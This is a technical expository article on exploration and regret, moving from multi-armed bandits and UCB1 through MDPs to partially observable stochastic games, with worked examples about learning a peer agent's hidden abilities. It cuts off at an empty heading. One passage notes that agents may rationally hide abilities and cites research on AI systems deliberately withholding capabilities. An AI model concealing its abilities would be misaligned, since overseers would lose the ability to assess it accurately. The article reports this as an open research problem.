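# Exploration and regret in partially observable stochastic games among learning agents

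## What do exploration and regret mean for one learner facing a fixed problem?

A partially observable stochastic game (POSG) is a mathematical model of several agents who act over time in a shared world that none of them sees in full. In each round, every agent receives an observation, picks an action and collects a reward. The actions, together with chance, determine how the world changes before the next round. Card players fit this description, as do rival firms that see each other's prices but not each other's costs. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the model to AI agents that are built on language models and choose which of their peers to consult. Agents in such games usually start without knowing something important, often what the other agents can do, and they learn it by acting.

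An agent explores when it chooses an action partly to learn from it, accepting less expected immediate reward than a familiar option would give. Researchers usually measure how well an agent explores by its regret, the reward it missed compared with some alternative behaviour, called the comparator. Both ideas were developed in a much simpler setting than a POSG, with one learner and a fixed problem.

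### The bandit problem

The multi-armed bandit models one learner facing a fixed problem. It is named after a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic version, in which the learner picks one of K options in each of T rounds. Each option's rewards, which are numbers between 0 and 1, follow a fixed probability distribution that the learner does not know. After each pick, the learner sees the reward from the chosen option but not what the others would have given.

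That last condition makes the problem hard. An investor who buys one stock each morning can read the prices of all the others in the evening paper, so choosing the stock with the best average so far works well. In medical trials, the problem's original application, a doctor who gives a patient one drug never learns how the same patient would have done on another. A doctor who only prescribes the drug with the best record so far is exploiting, which means making the best near-term choice on present knowledge. Trying a less familiar drug to learn more about it is exploration.

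To score a learner, let μ(a) be the average reward of option a, let M be the largest of these averages, and let aₜ be the option that the learner picks in round t. Regret after T rounds is then

R(T) = M·T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)].

The comparator is a player who knows the best option and picks it every time. Equivalently, regret is the number of times the learner picked each inferior option multiplied by that option's gap (how far its average reward falls below M), summed over all inferior options. Because the formula uses average rewards, a lucky streak on a bad option does not lower regret. The formula also uses M, which the learner does not know, so the learner cannot calculate its own regret, though someone analysing it from outside can.

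Theorists mostly care about how regret grows with T. Linear regret grows in proportion to T, which means the learner keeps losing at a steady rate. If regret is sublinear, it grows more slowly than T, and the average regret per round goes to zero.

### How a greedy learner gets stuck

A greedy learner faces two options that succeed with probability 0.6 and 0.5. A success gives a reward of 1 and a failure gives 0. The learner tries each option once, then always chooses the one with the higher observed average so far, breaking ties at random. The first two rounds have four possible outcomes.

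| First try of the 0.6 option | First try of the 0.5 option | Probability | What the greedy learner does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| fails | succeeds | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | stays with the worse option forever |
| succeeds | fails | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | stays with the better option forever |
| fails | fails | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | picks at random until one succeeds, then stays with it forever |
| succeeds | succeeds | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | may switch for a while, and can still settle on the worse option |

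The case in the top row causes the harm, because the learner never tries the better option again. The better option's average therefore stays at exactly 0. The worse option's average can fall a long way but can never reach 0, because that option has already succeeded once. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) contains a short proof along these lines.

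So with probability 0.2 the learner permanently loses 0.1 per round, and its expected regret is at least about 0.02 per round, or 20,000 over a million rounds. The actual figure is higher. For example, when both first tries fail, the worse option succeeds before the better one does about 45 percent of the time, which adds roughly another 9,000.

If the learner starts by trying each option five times instead of once, the chance that the better option fails every time while the worse succeeds at least once drops to about one in a hundred. Regret is still linear, because the learner has a fixed chance of losing at a fixed rate forever. The same 2026 proof covers any learner that explores for a fixed number of rounds, set in advance, and then turns greedy.

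*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) explains when this trap exists. It considers learners who know in advance a list of possible worlds, each of which assigns an average reward to every option. Suppose the list includes the true world (0.6, 0.5) and a false world (0.4, 0.5). A learner who plays only the second option gathers data that fit both worlds equally well, and in the false world that option is the best. Slivkins and colleagues call the false world a decoy. They prove that, for finite lists, a greedy learner can get permanently stuck if a decoy exists and has sublinear regret if none does. If the learner knew that the two averages sum to 1.1, enough plays of the worse option would reveal the value of the better one, and a greedy learner would then switch. Most problems of interest do not rule out decoys in this way.

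A cruder remedy is to pick an option at random in, say, one round out of ten. The learner then cannot stay stuck, but half of the random picks fall on the worse option even after the evidence is overwhelming. Over a million rounds, this loses at least 5,000, and the loss still grows linearly with the number of rounds. The random picks therefore have to become rarer as evidence comes in, and it is hard to set how quickly they should do so.

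### Optimism and the UCB1 rule

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, gave a rule that needs no such setting. UCB1, short for upper confidence bound, works like this:

1. Try every option once.
2. For each option, compute the average reward so far.
3. Add a bonus of √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of rounds played so far and n is the number of times the learner has tried that option.
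4. Pick the option with the highest total, record the reward, and go back to step 2.

The bonus is a margin of error that narrows as an option is tried more often. Adding it to the option's average reward gives roughly the highest value the option could plausibly have. This is an application of a general principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty, which *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes as identifying all the environments consistent with the data and acting as if the most favourable of them were true. The learner earns a high reward if the optimism is right; otherwise, the disappointing result lowers the estimate or narrows the margin, and the learner tries another option.

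If UCB1 starts with the same results that misled the greedy learner, one failure for the better option and one success for the worse, it also follows the worse option at first. But the better option's bonus grows because the logarithm keeps rising while its n stays at 1. After six rounds, even if the worse option has succeeded all five times, its total is 1 + 0.85 = 1.85, while the better option's is 0 + 1.89 = 1.89. UCB1 therefore returns to the better option by the seventh round at the latest.

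UCB1 also limits how often it returns to the worse option. Suppose that option has had more than 8 ln T / 0.1² trials, or about 11,050 when T is a million rounds. Its bonus is then under 0.05, half the gap between the options. Barring a rare fluke, its observed average is within one bonus of the true 0.5, so its total of average plus bonus is below 0.6. The better option's total, barring a similar fluke, is above its true average of 0.6, so UCB1 picks the better option. About 11,050 picks of the worse option, each losing 0.1, produce a regret of about 1,105, and the allowance for flukes adds less than 1. Auer and colleagues prove this upper bound of about 1,106 over a million rounds, compared with a lower bound of 20,000 for the greedy learner.

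The 20,000 is a lower bound on the greedy learner's average loss, while the 1,106 is an upper bound on UCB1's. *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) points out that standard upper bounds of this sort can be far too pessimistic for a particular problem or a finite number of rounds. Below about 7,000 rounds, the upper bound in this example is higher than the loss from picking the worse option every time, so it guarantees nothing. It drops below the greedy learner's lower bound of 0.02 per round only after some 43,000 rounds. In a run of fifty or a hundred rounds, the theorem gives no reason to prefer UCB1, though it may still work well in practice.

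Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that any strategy that does well across problems of this kind must keep choosing inferior options, so that both the number of these choices and the regret grow at least as fast as ln T. In the example, the leading term of their bound gives a regret of about 68 over a million rounds. When the gap between options is tiny, the 1/gap factor in the UCB1 bound becomes very large, even though each mistake adds almost no regret. For such cases, *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) gives a companion bound that does not depend on the gaps and grows as √(K·T·log T), which is still sublinear in T.

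### When actions change the situation

In a bandit problem, the learner's choice does not affect the rewards available later. A Markov decision process (MDP) removes this restriction by adding a state, which summarizes everything relevant to what happens next. The current state and the learner's action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward through a fixed law. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the comparator is the best policy, which a planner who knew the law could compute. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) describes regret as what the learner loses by not knowing the MDP.

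The UCRL2 algorithm applies optimism to MDPs. It keeps margins of error around its estimates of every reward and transition probability, finds the most favourable MDP within those margins, follows the best policy for that MDP for a while, and then updates its estimates. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2020), in *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality*, quote the original guarantee that, with S states and A actions, regret over T steps grows no faster than D·S·√(A·T), leaving out logarithmic factors. D is the diameter, the time needed to get from one state to another by the quickest route, for the worst pair of states. With a larger diameter, a learner can take longer to get back from a bad state, and the guarantee weakens in proportion.

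If the learner can enter a state from which it cannot return, D is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Part of the difficulty lies in the learning problem itself. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) constructs a family of MDPs that differ only in an unknown number ε. If ε is above zero, one action is best and leads to a long-run average reward of 1; if ε is exactly zero, another action is best and the average is 1/2. The diameter is 1/ε. After any finite number of failures, the learner still cannot distinguish a very small ε from zero, and the paper proves that without prior knowledge no efficient learner can achieve logarithmic regret in the zero case.

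Many models avoid this difficulty by dividing learning into episodes. The world resets to its starting conditions after a set number of steps, so a mistake can ruin at most one episode. Regret is then the number of episodes times the expected reward of the best policy for one episode, minus the total expected reward of the policies the learner used. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) define regret this way in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, where each episode contains a few bandit rounds.

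In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the learner no longer sees the state, only observations that depend on it. A policy must therefore choose actions based on the history, the sequence of the learner's past actions and observations. This changes what regret includes. For example, a mechanic might get a different car every morning, with one of two faults, and be able to run a slow diagnostic test before choosing a repair. Even a mechanic who knows how common each fault is and how reliable the test is may do best to run it. If so, the comparator runs it too, and the time it takes doesn't add to regret. Regret includes only the losses from having to learn how common the faults are or how reliable the test is.

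If the same car instead comes back every morning with the same fault, the fault is a permanent feature of the problem. The best policy for this problem makes the right repair at once, so every test the mechanic runs adds to regret. Not knowing a fact therefore adds to regret when the modeller treats that fact as part of the fixed law, but not when the modeller treats it as a state that changes between episodes.

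### Regret against a sequence held still

A separate line of work drops the fixed law altogether. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, make no statistical assumptions about where rewards come from; an adversary may choose them. With no average rewards to refer to, the comparator has to come from the record of what happened. External regret is the shortfall against the best single option, on the assumption that everything else would have gone exactly as it did. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, write this for losses. In terms of rewards, where rₜ may depend on all the learner's actions up to round t, it is the largest value, over all options a, of the expected sum over rounds of

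rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, aₜ).

The learner's past actions are the same in both terms. Only the current action differs.

This comparison is right when an adversary fixes all the rewards before the first round, because the learner's choices can't change them. It goes wrong when actions affect later rewards. Suppose a farmer has one field. Harvesting fresh soil yields 1 and leaves the soil tired. Harvesting tired soil yields 0.2 and leaves it tired. A year of rest yields nothing and makes the soil fresh again. Starting with fresh soil, a farmer who harvests every year for a century collects 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, while the policy "harvest when fresh, rest when tired" collects 50.

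When the farm is treated as an MDP, the farmer's regret is at least 29.2, because the comparison policy is evaluated on the soil conditions it would have produced. External regret keeps the soil conditions that actually occurred, which were fresh for one year and tired for 99. Under those conditions, the only other fixed action is to rest every year, which yields nothing, so the farmer's external regret is zero. Regret in an MDP can account for how the state would have changed under another policy because the rule for how the state changes is fixed. When the thing that changes is another player, a like-for-like comparison needs some account of how that player would have responded. Arora and colleagues propose policy regret for this purpose.

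### Five assumptions

For a single learner, then, low regret is good evidence of good play. The inference depends on five assumptions.

1. Nobody reacts to the learner. A slot machine pays the same whoever pulls the lever, and the state of an MDP responds to actions only by a law that never changes. Slivkins gives everyday cases that break the assumption, such as a website whose users change their habits because an algorithm keeps adjusting the layout. In those cases which option is best can depend on what the learner has been doing.

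2. Mistakes can be undone. Bandit problems satisfy this trivially, episodic ones by resetting, and other MDPs by having a finite diameter. Recent theory still relies on it: *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) is about "communicating" MDPs, which are those with a finite diameter.

3. Observations suffice to estimate values. UCB1 works because every trial of an option is a fair sample of what that option pays. If two situations that call for different actions look identical from where the learner stands, repetition alone will not separate them. Even simple settings are unsettled here. Banihashem and colleagues call it an open question what happens to their chain of bandit learners when each sees only part of the earlier history.

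4. The options and the possible worlds are listed in advance. UCB1 begins by trying everything once, which presupposes a complete list. Learners who exploit known structure need a second list, of possible reward functions, with the true one somewhere on it; Slivkins and colleagues call this condition realizability. An ability that nobody thought to put on the list gets no optimism bonus.

5. Only the learner's own reward counts. In the model of Banihashem and colleagues a succession of self-interested agents face the same two unknown options. Each makes a few choices, sees everything that earlier agents saw, and explores only as far as it pays within those few choices. In their main model, for any fixed number of choices per agent, there is a positive probability that the agents collectively give up on the better option after finitely many tries, and the group's expected regret grows linearly.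 Each agent's plan is the best one for itself on the evidence it has. The benefit of further exploration would have gone to those who came later.

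## How does a partially observable stochastic game represent abilities nobody has seen?

Unlike a bandit problem, a POSG can include more than one agent. It treats whatever an agent can't see about the others, including their abilities, as part of a hidden state of the world. Each agent can then assign probabilities to the possible hidden states and update them as it makes observations. This works even for abilities that nobody has displayed yet, provided the modeller has thought of them.

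### The parts of the model

Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein (2004), in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, introduced the POSG to artificial intelligence research. In a companion paper with the same title, Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004) define it by these parts:

- a finite set of agents, numbered 1 to n
- a finite set of states, and a probability distribution b₀ from which chance draws the first one
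- for each agent i, a set of actions Aᵢ and a set of observations Oᵢ
- a rule P(s′, o | s, a), the probability that the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) in state s leads to state s′ and gives the agents the observations o = (o₁, …, oₙ)
- for each agent i, a reward function Rᵢ(s, a), which depends on the state and on everyone's actions

All agents act at once, and each receives only its own observation. Agent i's policy πᵢ assigns a probability to each action after each possible history of the agent's own observations and actions. A learning algorithm is also a policy, because it chooses each action based on past experience. Each agent tries to maximize its expected total reward over the horizon, the number of rounds.

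Several older models are POSGs with something removed.

| Restriction | Resulting model |
|---|---|
| There is only one agent | POMDP |
| There is only one agent, and it sees the state | MDP |
| Every agent sees the state | stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 |
| All agents receive the same reward | decentralized POMDP, or Dec-POMDP |

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a small example of a Dec-POMDP. A victim is behind the left or the right door with equal probability. Each of two rescuers gets a private signal that points to the correct door with probability 0.8, and must then enter a door. Each scores 10 if both enter the victim's door and −10 if both enter the empty one. If they split up, each gets a penalty. The state is the victim's door, and each history consists of one signal. A rescuer has four policies that don't randomize: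 follow the signal, do the opposite, always go left or always go right.

In a POMDP, a single learner can replace its history with a belief, which assigns a probability to each state, without losing anything useful. A rescuer whose signal is "left" believes with probability 0.8 that the victim is on the left. That isn't enough to choose a door, because the score also depends on where the other rescuer goes, which depends on a signal the first rescuer never sees. An agent therefore needs a joint belief about the state and the other agents' histories. The others' actions depend in turn on their beliefs about its history, and this nesting of beliefs has no end. Garrido-Merchán notes that no finite summary of an agent's history is sufficient in general.

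### Best responses and Nash equilibria

An agent's best response is a policy that maximizes its expected total reward, given the other agents' policies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each policy is a best response to the rest, so no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

An equilibrium can be a poor outcome even when everyone wants the same thing. Suppose the penalty for splitting up is 20. If both rescuers follow their signals, they both choose correctly with probability 0.64, both choose wrongly with probability 0.04 and split up with probability 0.32. Their expected score is 6.4 − 0.4 − 6.4 = −0.4. If both always go left, their expected score is 0, which is the best they can do. Both pairs of policies are equilibria. If one rescuer follows the signals, the other would split up from them far more often by doing anything else. If one always goes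 left, the pair would split up whenever the other went right.

With a penalty of only 2, the best pair of policies is to follow the signals, which yields 5.36. The signals are equally accurate in both cases, so an observer who sees two rescuers ignore their signals can't conclude that the rescuers are unable to use them.

### The cost of solving a known game

The most direct way to find an equilibrium is to list every plan each agent could follow, where a plan specifies an action after every possible sequence of observations. *State Uncertainty*, a textbook chapter, illustrates this with two caregivers who each hear a baby crying or silent and can feed it, sing to it or ignore it. With three actions and two observations, a caregiver has 3^(2^d − 1) plans for d rounds, which is 27 for two rounds, 2,187 for three, about 14 million for four and about 618 trillion for five.

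The algorithm of Hansen and colleagues builds plans one round at a time. It discards a plan if some alternative does at least as well in every state and against every plan the other agents might follow. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues tested it on two transmitters sharing a radio channel, where messages collide if both send at once. A brute-force method ran out of memory after three rounds. The pruning algorithm completed four and kept about 1 percent of the plans that brute force would have produced, but the number of plans still grew quickly.

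No algorithm can avoid this growth in every game. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013), which dates back to the early 2000s, proved that Dec-POMDPs with two or more agents are NEXP-complete when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. The problem is to decide whether some joint policy earns at least a given total reward. NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time) is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed "yes" in exponential time. Since this problem is among the hardest in the class, it has no polynomial-time algorithm, and any exact method most likely takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Single-agent POMDPs, by comparison, can be solved exactly in exponential time.

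The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles of given types can fill a large grid, given rules about which types may sit next to each other. In the game, chance picks two positions on the grid and shows one to each agent, and each agent names a tile for its position. They lose a point if their answers can't belong to the same valid tiling. Neither agent knows which position the other has seen, so they can be sure of losing nothing only if they have agreed in advance on a valid tiling of the entire grid. A position takes only a few bits to describe, so a small game can encode an exponentially large grid. The game is hard because the agents observe separately. If they could both see both positions, they would only have to choose two tiles that fit.

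Competition makes the problem even harder. Goldsmith and Mundhenk's *Competition adds complexity* proves that deciding whether one team of agents can guarantee itself a positive expected reward, whatever an equally large opposing team does, is complete for a class above NEXP that also allows calls to a solver for NP problems. Allen's *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* gives a result at the same level for another notion of rational competition between two teams.

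Some restrictions make the cooperative problem easier to solve. Goldsmith and Mundhenk show that it is only NP-complete if each agent reacts just to its latest observation. But such an agent can't accumulate evidence about a peer. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identifies cooperative problems that algorithms can solve in polynomial time under conditions such as independent transitions, where one agent's actions don't affect how another's part of the state changes. That condition fails if a peer improves by being consulted.

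All these results assume that the solver has a full description of the game, including the probability of each hidden ability. Learning an unknown game raises further difficulties.

### Ability as a hidden type

Before 1967, game theorists had no standard way to model players who don't know what game they are in. The economist John Harsanyi proposed that chance first draws a type for each player from a probability distribution that all the players know. Each player sees its own type but not the others'. The type can stand for anything private. Garrido-Merchán's examples include an agent's capability, its goal, and its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a language model).

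The distribution over types affects how the players should act before anyone has displayed an ability. In Garrido-Merchán's example, a firm may enter a market, and the incumbent must decide whether to fight it without knowing whether it is strong or weak. Fighting earns the incumbent −1 against a strong entrant and 2 against a weak one, while accommodating earns 1 against either. If both types would enter, and the entrant is strong with probability 0.6, fighting has an expected payoff of 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = 0.2, so the incumbent accommodates. Fighting would be better only if the probability of a strong entrant were below one third. A weak entrant therefore benefits from the high probability that an entrant is strong.

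A modeller puts a type into a POSG by adding it to the state. If the original state is s and the peer's type is θ, the new state is the pair (s, θ), and θ stays the same from round to round. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards, do the same when they treat an unknown feature of a task as a hidden variable. The learner then observes only part of the state and can use its observations to infer θ.

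Like the mechanic's tests on the faulty cars, the questions needed to identify a peer's type add to regret if the same peer returns in every episode, but not if each episode has a new, randomly drawn peer.

### Updating a belief about a peer

Suppose a learner can ask a peer questions, as in the setting of Choi and colleagues, where agents choose whom to consult. A strong peer answers correctly 90 percent of the time and a weak one 50 percent. The learner first gives each type a probability of one half, and the peer then answers two questions correctly.

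A strong peer would answer both questions correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and a weak one with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The two types were equally likely beforehand, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the peer is strong is now 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.25), or about 0.764. The learner should therefore expect a correct third answer with probability of about 0.764 × 0.9 + 0.236 × 0.5, or 81 percent.

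This assumes that the peer's ability is fixed. The same answers would support different conclusions if a weak peer improved with practice, answering the first question correctly with probability 0.5, the second with probability 0.7 and all later ones with probability 0.9.

| First two answers | Probability of "strong" if ability is fixed | Probability of "strong" if a weak peer improves |
|---|---|---|
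| correct, correct | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| correct, wrong | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| wrong, correct | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| wrong, wrong | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Only the number of correct answers matters if the peer's ability is fixed, but the order also matters if the peer improves with practice, because we would expect a weak peer who is improving to make a mistake and then answer correctly. From the third question on, the two types perform equally well, so further answers can't reveal which type the peer was. After two correct answers, the learner's belief therefore stays at 0.70 however many more questions it asks, but its forecast of a correct third answer is 90 percent, compared with 81 percent under the fixed-ability model.

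A different learning rule would change the numbers again. If a weak peer jumps to 90 percent only after making a mistake, a weak peer that gives two correct answers hasn't improved yet, and the belief is back at 0.76. Events the learner never saw can matter as much. If another agent has already asked a peer two questions, and the peer improves with practice as in the table, it is right 90 percent of the time whichever type it was originally, so the learner can't infer that type from its answers. The learner therefore needs a model of how the peer learns and a belief about the peer's history to interpret an answer.

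If the learner knows the peer's learning rule, it can treat the peer's current skill as a latent state that changes by a known law. Garrido-Merchán states the general result that when the other agents follow fixed policies with finite memories the learner can't see, the learner faces a POMDP whose hidden state includes those memories. A learning rule that never changes counts as a fixed policy if it needs only finite memory. If the learner doesn't know the rule, it needs a prior over possible rules, which is hard to construct when the peer is trying to learn about the learner in the same way.

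### Peers who hold beliefs of their own

In type-based reasoning, a common shortcut, an agent lists a few policies that the other agent might be following and updates their probabilities. *POSGGym* (Schwartz, Newbury and colleagues, 2025) describes a driver approaching an intersection who considers two policies for the other car, one cautious and one aggressive. If the other car barely slows down, the aggressive policy becomes more probable, and the driver can leave more room. The method suits ad hoc teamwork, where an agent must cooperate with unfamiliar teammates.

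Schwartz and colleagues also tested what happens when the list is wrong. They compared planning, reinforcement learning and a combination of the two across a range of games, with familiar and unfamiliar partners. The combination could beat either method alone when its models of the environment and the other agents were correct, but it could do worse when its model of the other agents was incorrect.

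Even a good list of policies may not account for an agent that learns. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), a survey of methods for modelling other agents, reports that early methods assumed fixed behaviour to avoid tracking changes, while more recent ones allow for varying degrees of adaptation. The survey also notes that the modelling agent may not know which parts of the past the other agent uses in its decisions, and that its predictions can be very unreliable if it can't work this out.

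The interactive POMDP, which Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi proposed in 2005, includes the other agent's reasoning in the hidden state. Each agent has beliefs about the world and about models of the others, which can include the others' beliefs about the agent itself. A learner could consider, for example, that a peer is answering carefully because it expects the learner to choose a long-term partner soon. These beliefs can nest without end, so in practice the modeller has to cut them off at some depth. Garrido-Merchán reports that the full solution is computable only in the limit, though finitely nested approximations are computable for a finite horizon. The cutoff is an assumption about the peer, since a learner that reasons to depth two has no accurate model of a peer that reasons to depth three.

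### Abilities missing from the list

A POSG assumes that someone has listed all the actions and possible states in advance. A peer's ability can be hidden from every agent in the game, but the state space must include it.

Leaving out even an ordinary level of ability can mislead a learner. Suppose a peer is right 70 percent of the time, but the learner considers only 90 percent and 50 percent possible. After 70 correct answers to 100 questions, the learner gives 90 percent a probability below 0.001, because that result is even less likely at 90 percent than at 50 percent. The learner is therefore almost certain that the peer is right half the time, and more data make it more confident in this wrong answer.

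Allowing every accuracy between 0 and 100 percent would fix this example, but it wouldn't help with an ability of another kind, such as a peer's skill at checking proofs when the learner has only thought of asking it for facts. Bayes' rule multiplies prior probabilities, so a world that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever the learner observes. If "ask for a proof check" isn't among the learner's actions, the learner also never gets any data about that skill.

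Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, study a single decision maker that knows it may be unaware of some actions. They argue that unknown states cause no major problem, since a decision maker that reaches a new state can continue with standard methods. Unknown actions are harder, because the decision maker can't try them until it has discovered them. They therefore add an action called explore, which represents searching for new actions. In chess, exploring would mean thinking, and in an unfamiliar video game it would mean pressing buttons to see what happens.

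Suppose one useful action remains undiscovered, and let D(t) be the probability that the search succeeds on attempt t after failing every time before. In one of their examples, D(t) = 1/(t + 1)², so the first attempt succeeds with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/9, and so on. The probability that t attempts all fail is

(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × … × (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1)).

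The probability that every attempt fails is 3/4 after one attempt and 2/3 after two, and it never drops to 1/2. Even a learner that knows the action exists and knows its reward is therefore more likely to fail than to find it, however many attempts it makes. If D(t) were 1/(t + 1) instead, the probability that t attempts all fail would be 1/(t + 1), which goes to zero, so a learner that kept trying would almost surely succeed.

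Halpern and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal play if every D(t) is below 1 and the sum D(1) + D(2) + D(3) + … is finite. If the sum is infinite, their algorithm URMAX eventually plays near-optimally, and it does so sooner when the sum grows faster. Random search through a finite set of possible actions is a favourable case because the chance of success doesn't fall over time.

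If a learner never finds the missing action, its regret depends on whether the comparator can use that action. A comparator that can use it earns more in every round, so the learner's regret grows linearly. Regret against the best action the learner has found can be zero, so a low value doesn't show whether the learner has missed a better one.

In a game, the action an agent doesn't know about may be a request to another agent. Its chance of discovering that action then also depends on the other agent, which may reveal its ability or keep quiet about it. Halpern and colleagues don't model this because they consider only one decision maker.

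A related debate in economics concerns whether an ordinary state space can represent an agent who is unaware of something. In 1998, Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini argued that it can't. Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)*, set out the theorem and dispute its significance. The proof runs roughly as follows, for an agent unaware of some ability X:

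1. An agent unaware of X is also unaware of being unaware of X.
2. An agent unaware of something doesn't know that she doesn't know it. So she doesn't know that she doesn't know that she is unaware of X.
3. Nobody can know that she is unaware of X, since knowing this would require thinking of X. "She doesn't know that she is unaware of X" is therefore true in every state.
4. In these models, an agent knows whatever is true in every state. So she does know that she doesn't know that she is unaware of X, which contradicts step 2.

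Fritz and Lederman object to step 3. A model includes some states only to represent what the agent considers possible, and they see no reason why the rules about awareness should hold in those states. Without that requirement, a model with three states can contain an unaware agent. They also distinguish three notions of unawareness: not attending to something, lacking the concepts to think of it, and being unable to process it. They conclude that an ordinary state space may be inadequate for one of these but see no such obstacle for the other two. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (Holliday, 2024) instead avoids the impossibility by slightly weakening one of the axioms.

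If Fritz and Lederman are right, a POSG can describe at least some learners who have overlooked a peer's ability. But the description only helps the modeller, who already knows about the ability and can write it down; the learner still has to discover it.

### What a missing display can mean

Even when an ability is on the learner's list, the learner may be unable to tell why a peer hasn't shown it. A peer that has never translated a contract in front of the learner may be unable to, may be unwilling to, or may never have had occasion to. If nobody has asked, and the peer wouldn't translate unprompted, the learner is equally likely to see no translation in all these cases, so seeing none should not change its belief.

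Asking a peer for a translation only partly reveals whether it can translate. Suppose the learner gives equal probability to the peer being unable, able and willing, or able but unwilling. An able and willing peer produces a good translation 90 percent of the time. The other two types never do, and their failures look the same. After one failed request, the probabilities of the three types are 1/2.1, 0.1/2.1 and 1/2.1, or about 0.48, 0.05 and 0.48. The probability that the peer has the ability has dropped from 0.67 to 0.52. Further failures bring it closer to 0.5 but never below, because they are equally likely whether the peer is unable or unwilling. The assumption that observations suffice to estimate values therefore fails here too.

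An agent can have good reasons to hide an ability. Garrido-Merchán points out that a player may rationally give up immediate reward to avoid revealing its type, which has no counterpart when there is only one agent. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists AI systems deliberately withholding abilities as an open problem.

The learner can distinguish inability from unwillingness only in a situation where the two would lead to different behaviour. For instance, if a translation became valuable to the peer, an unwilling peer might produce one, but an unable peer still couldn't. Another failure to translate would be evidence of inability only if the learner were right about what the peer wants, so it has to model the peer's goals as well as its abilities.

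## What counts as exploration when the other agents are learning too?

A learner might offer a silent peer something in return for translating a contract, to find out whether the peer is unable or merely unwilling to do it. The offer is a form of exploration, but unlike pulling a slot machine's arm, it may change the peer's later behavior. An agent in a game with other learners can explore at least four things, which differ in what the agent learns from a trial and what it gives up to run one.

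### Four things to explore

A manufacturer that buys parts from several suppliers could explore in each of these ways.

| What it explores | Example of a trial | What the trial reveals | What the trial may cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world | Sell in a new town | One sample of demand there | A day of lower sales |
| What others do or can do now | Order an unusual part | One sample of the supplier's present skill and willingness | The price of a failed order |
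| How others respond to different treatment | Offer a supplier a lower price | The supplier's answer, then its conduct in later deals | Worse terms in every later deal |
| Joint actions | Switch to a new standard along with the suppliers | The standard's value, but only if everyone switches at once | A loss whenever only some of them switch |

Single-learner theory covers the first row. There is less research on the second row than one might expect. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Coalition Formation under Uncertainty*, Chalkiadakis and Boutilier remark that research on team formation rarely considers agents who don't know their potential partners' abilities. They propose a model in which agents learn these abilities from experience.

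A single trial can also mix evidence about the world with evidence about the other agents. *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes Pommerman, a game in which players try to blow each other up. A bomb explodes ten time steps after a player places it, and the only reward comes at the end of the game. Players often win because their opponents accidentally blow themselves up. A learner that credits such a win to its own moves mistakes evidence about its opponents for evidence about its actions, and what it learned will no longer hold once the opponents learn to handle bombs.

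### How trying an agent differs from pulling an arm

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, list four things an action can affect: the learner's knowledge of the game, its knowledge of the other agents' strategies, its immediate reward and the others' future behaviour. Pulling a slot machine's arm yields a reward and some knowledge of the machine, but doesn't change the machine. A request to a peer, however, may change the peer by giving it practice, annoying it or revealing what the learner wants. Third parties may also see the request and change how they treat the learner.

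UCB1 narrows its margin of error with every pull of an arm because it assumes that all pulls of that arm sample the same distribution. That assumption fails for requests to a peer that learns, since the peer changes slightly from one request to the next. The average result may not describe the peer at any point in its learning, and it is least likely to describe how the peer will respond to the next request.

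Albrecht and Stone list the safe exploration of other agents as an open problem, because an exploratory action may change the other agent in unintended ways. They contrast it with fields such as experimental design, where researchers usually know an experiment's downsides and possible outcomes in advance. When one agent tests another, the long-term downsides are unknown at the start, and it may not even be clear what counts as the outcome.

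### Pricing a trial by looking ahead

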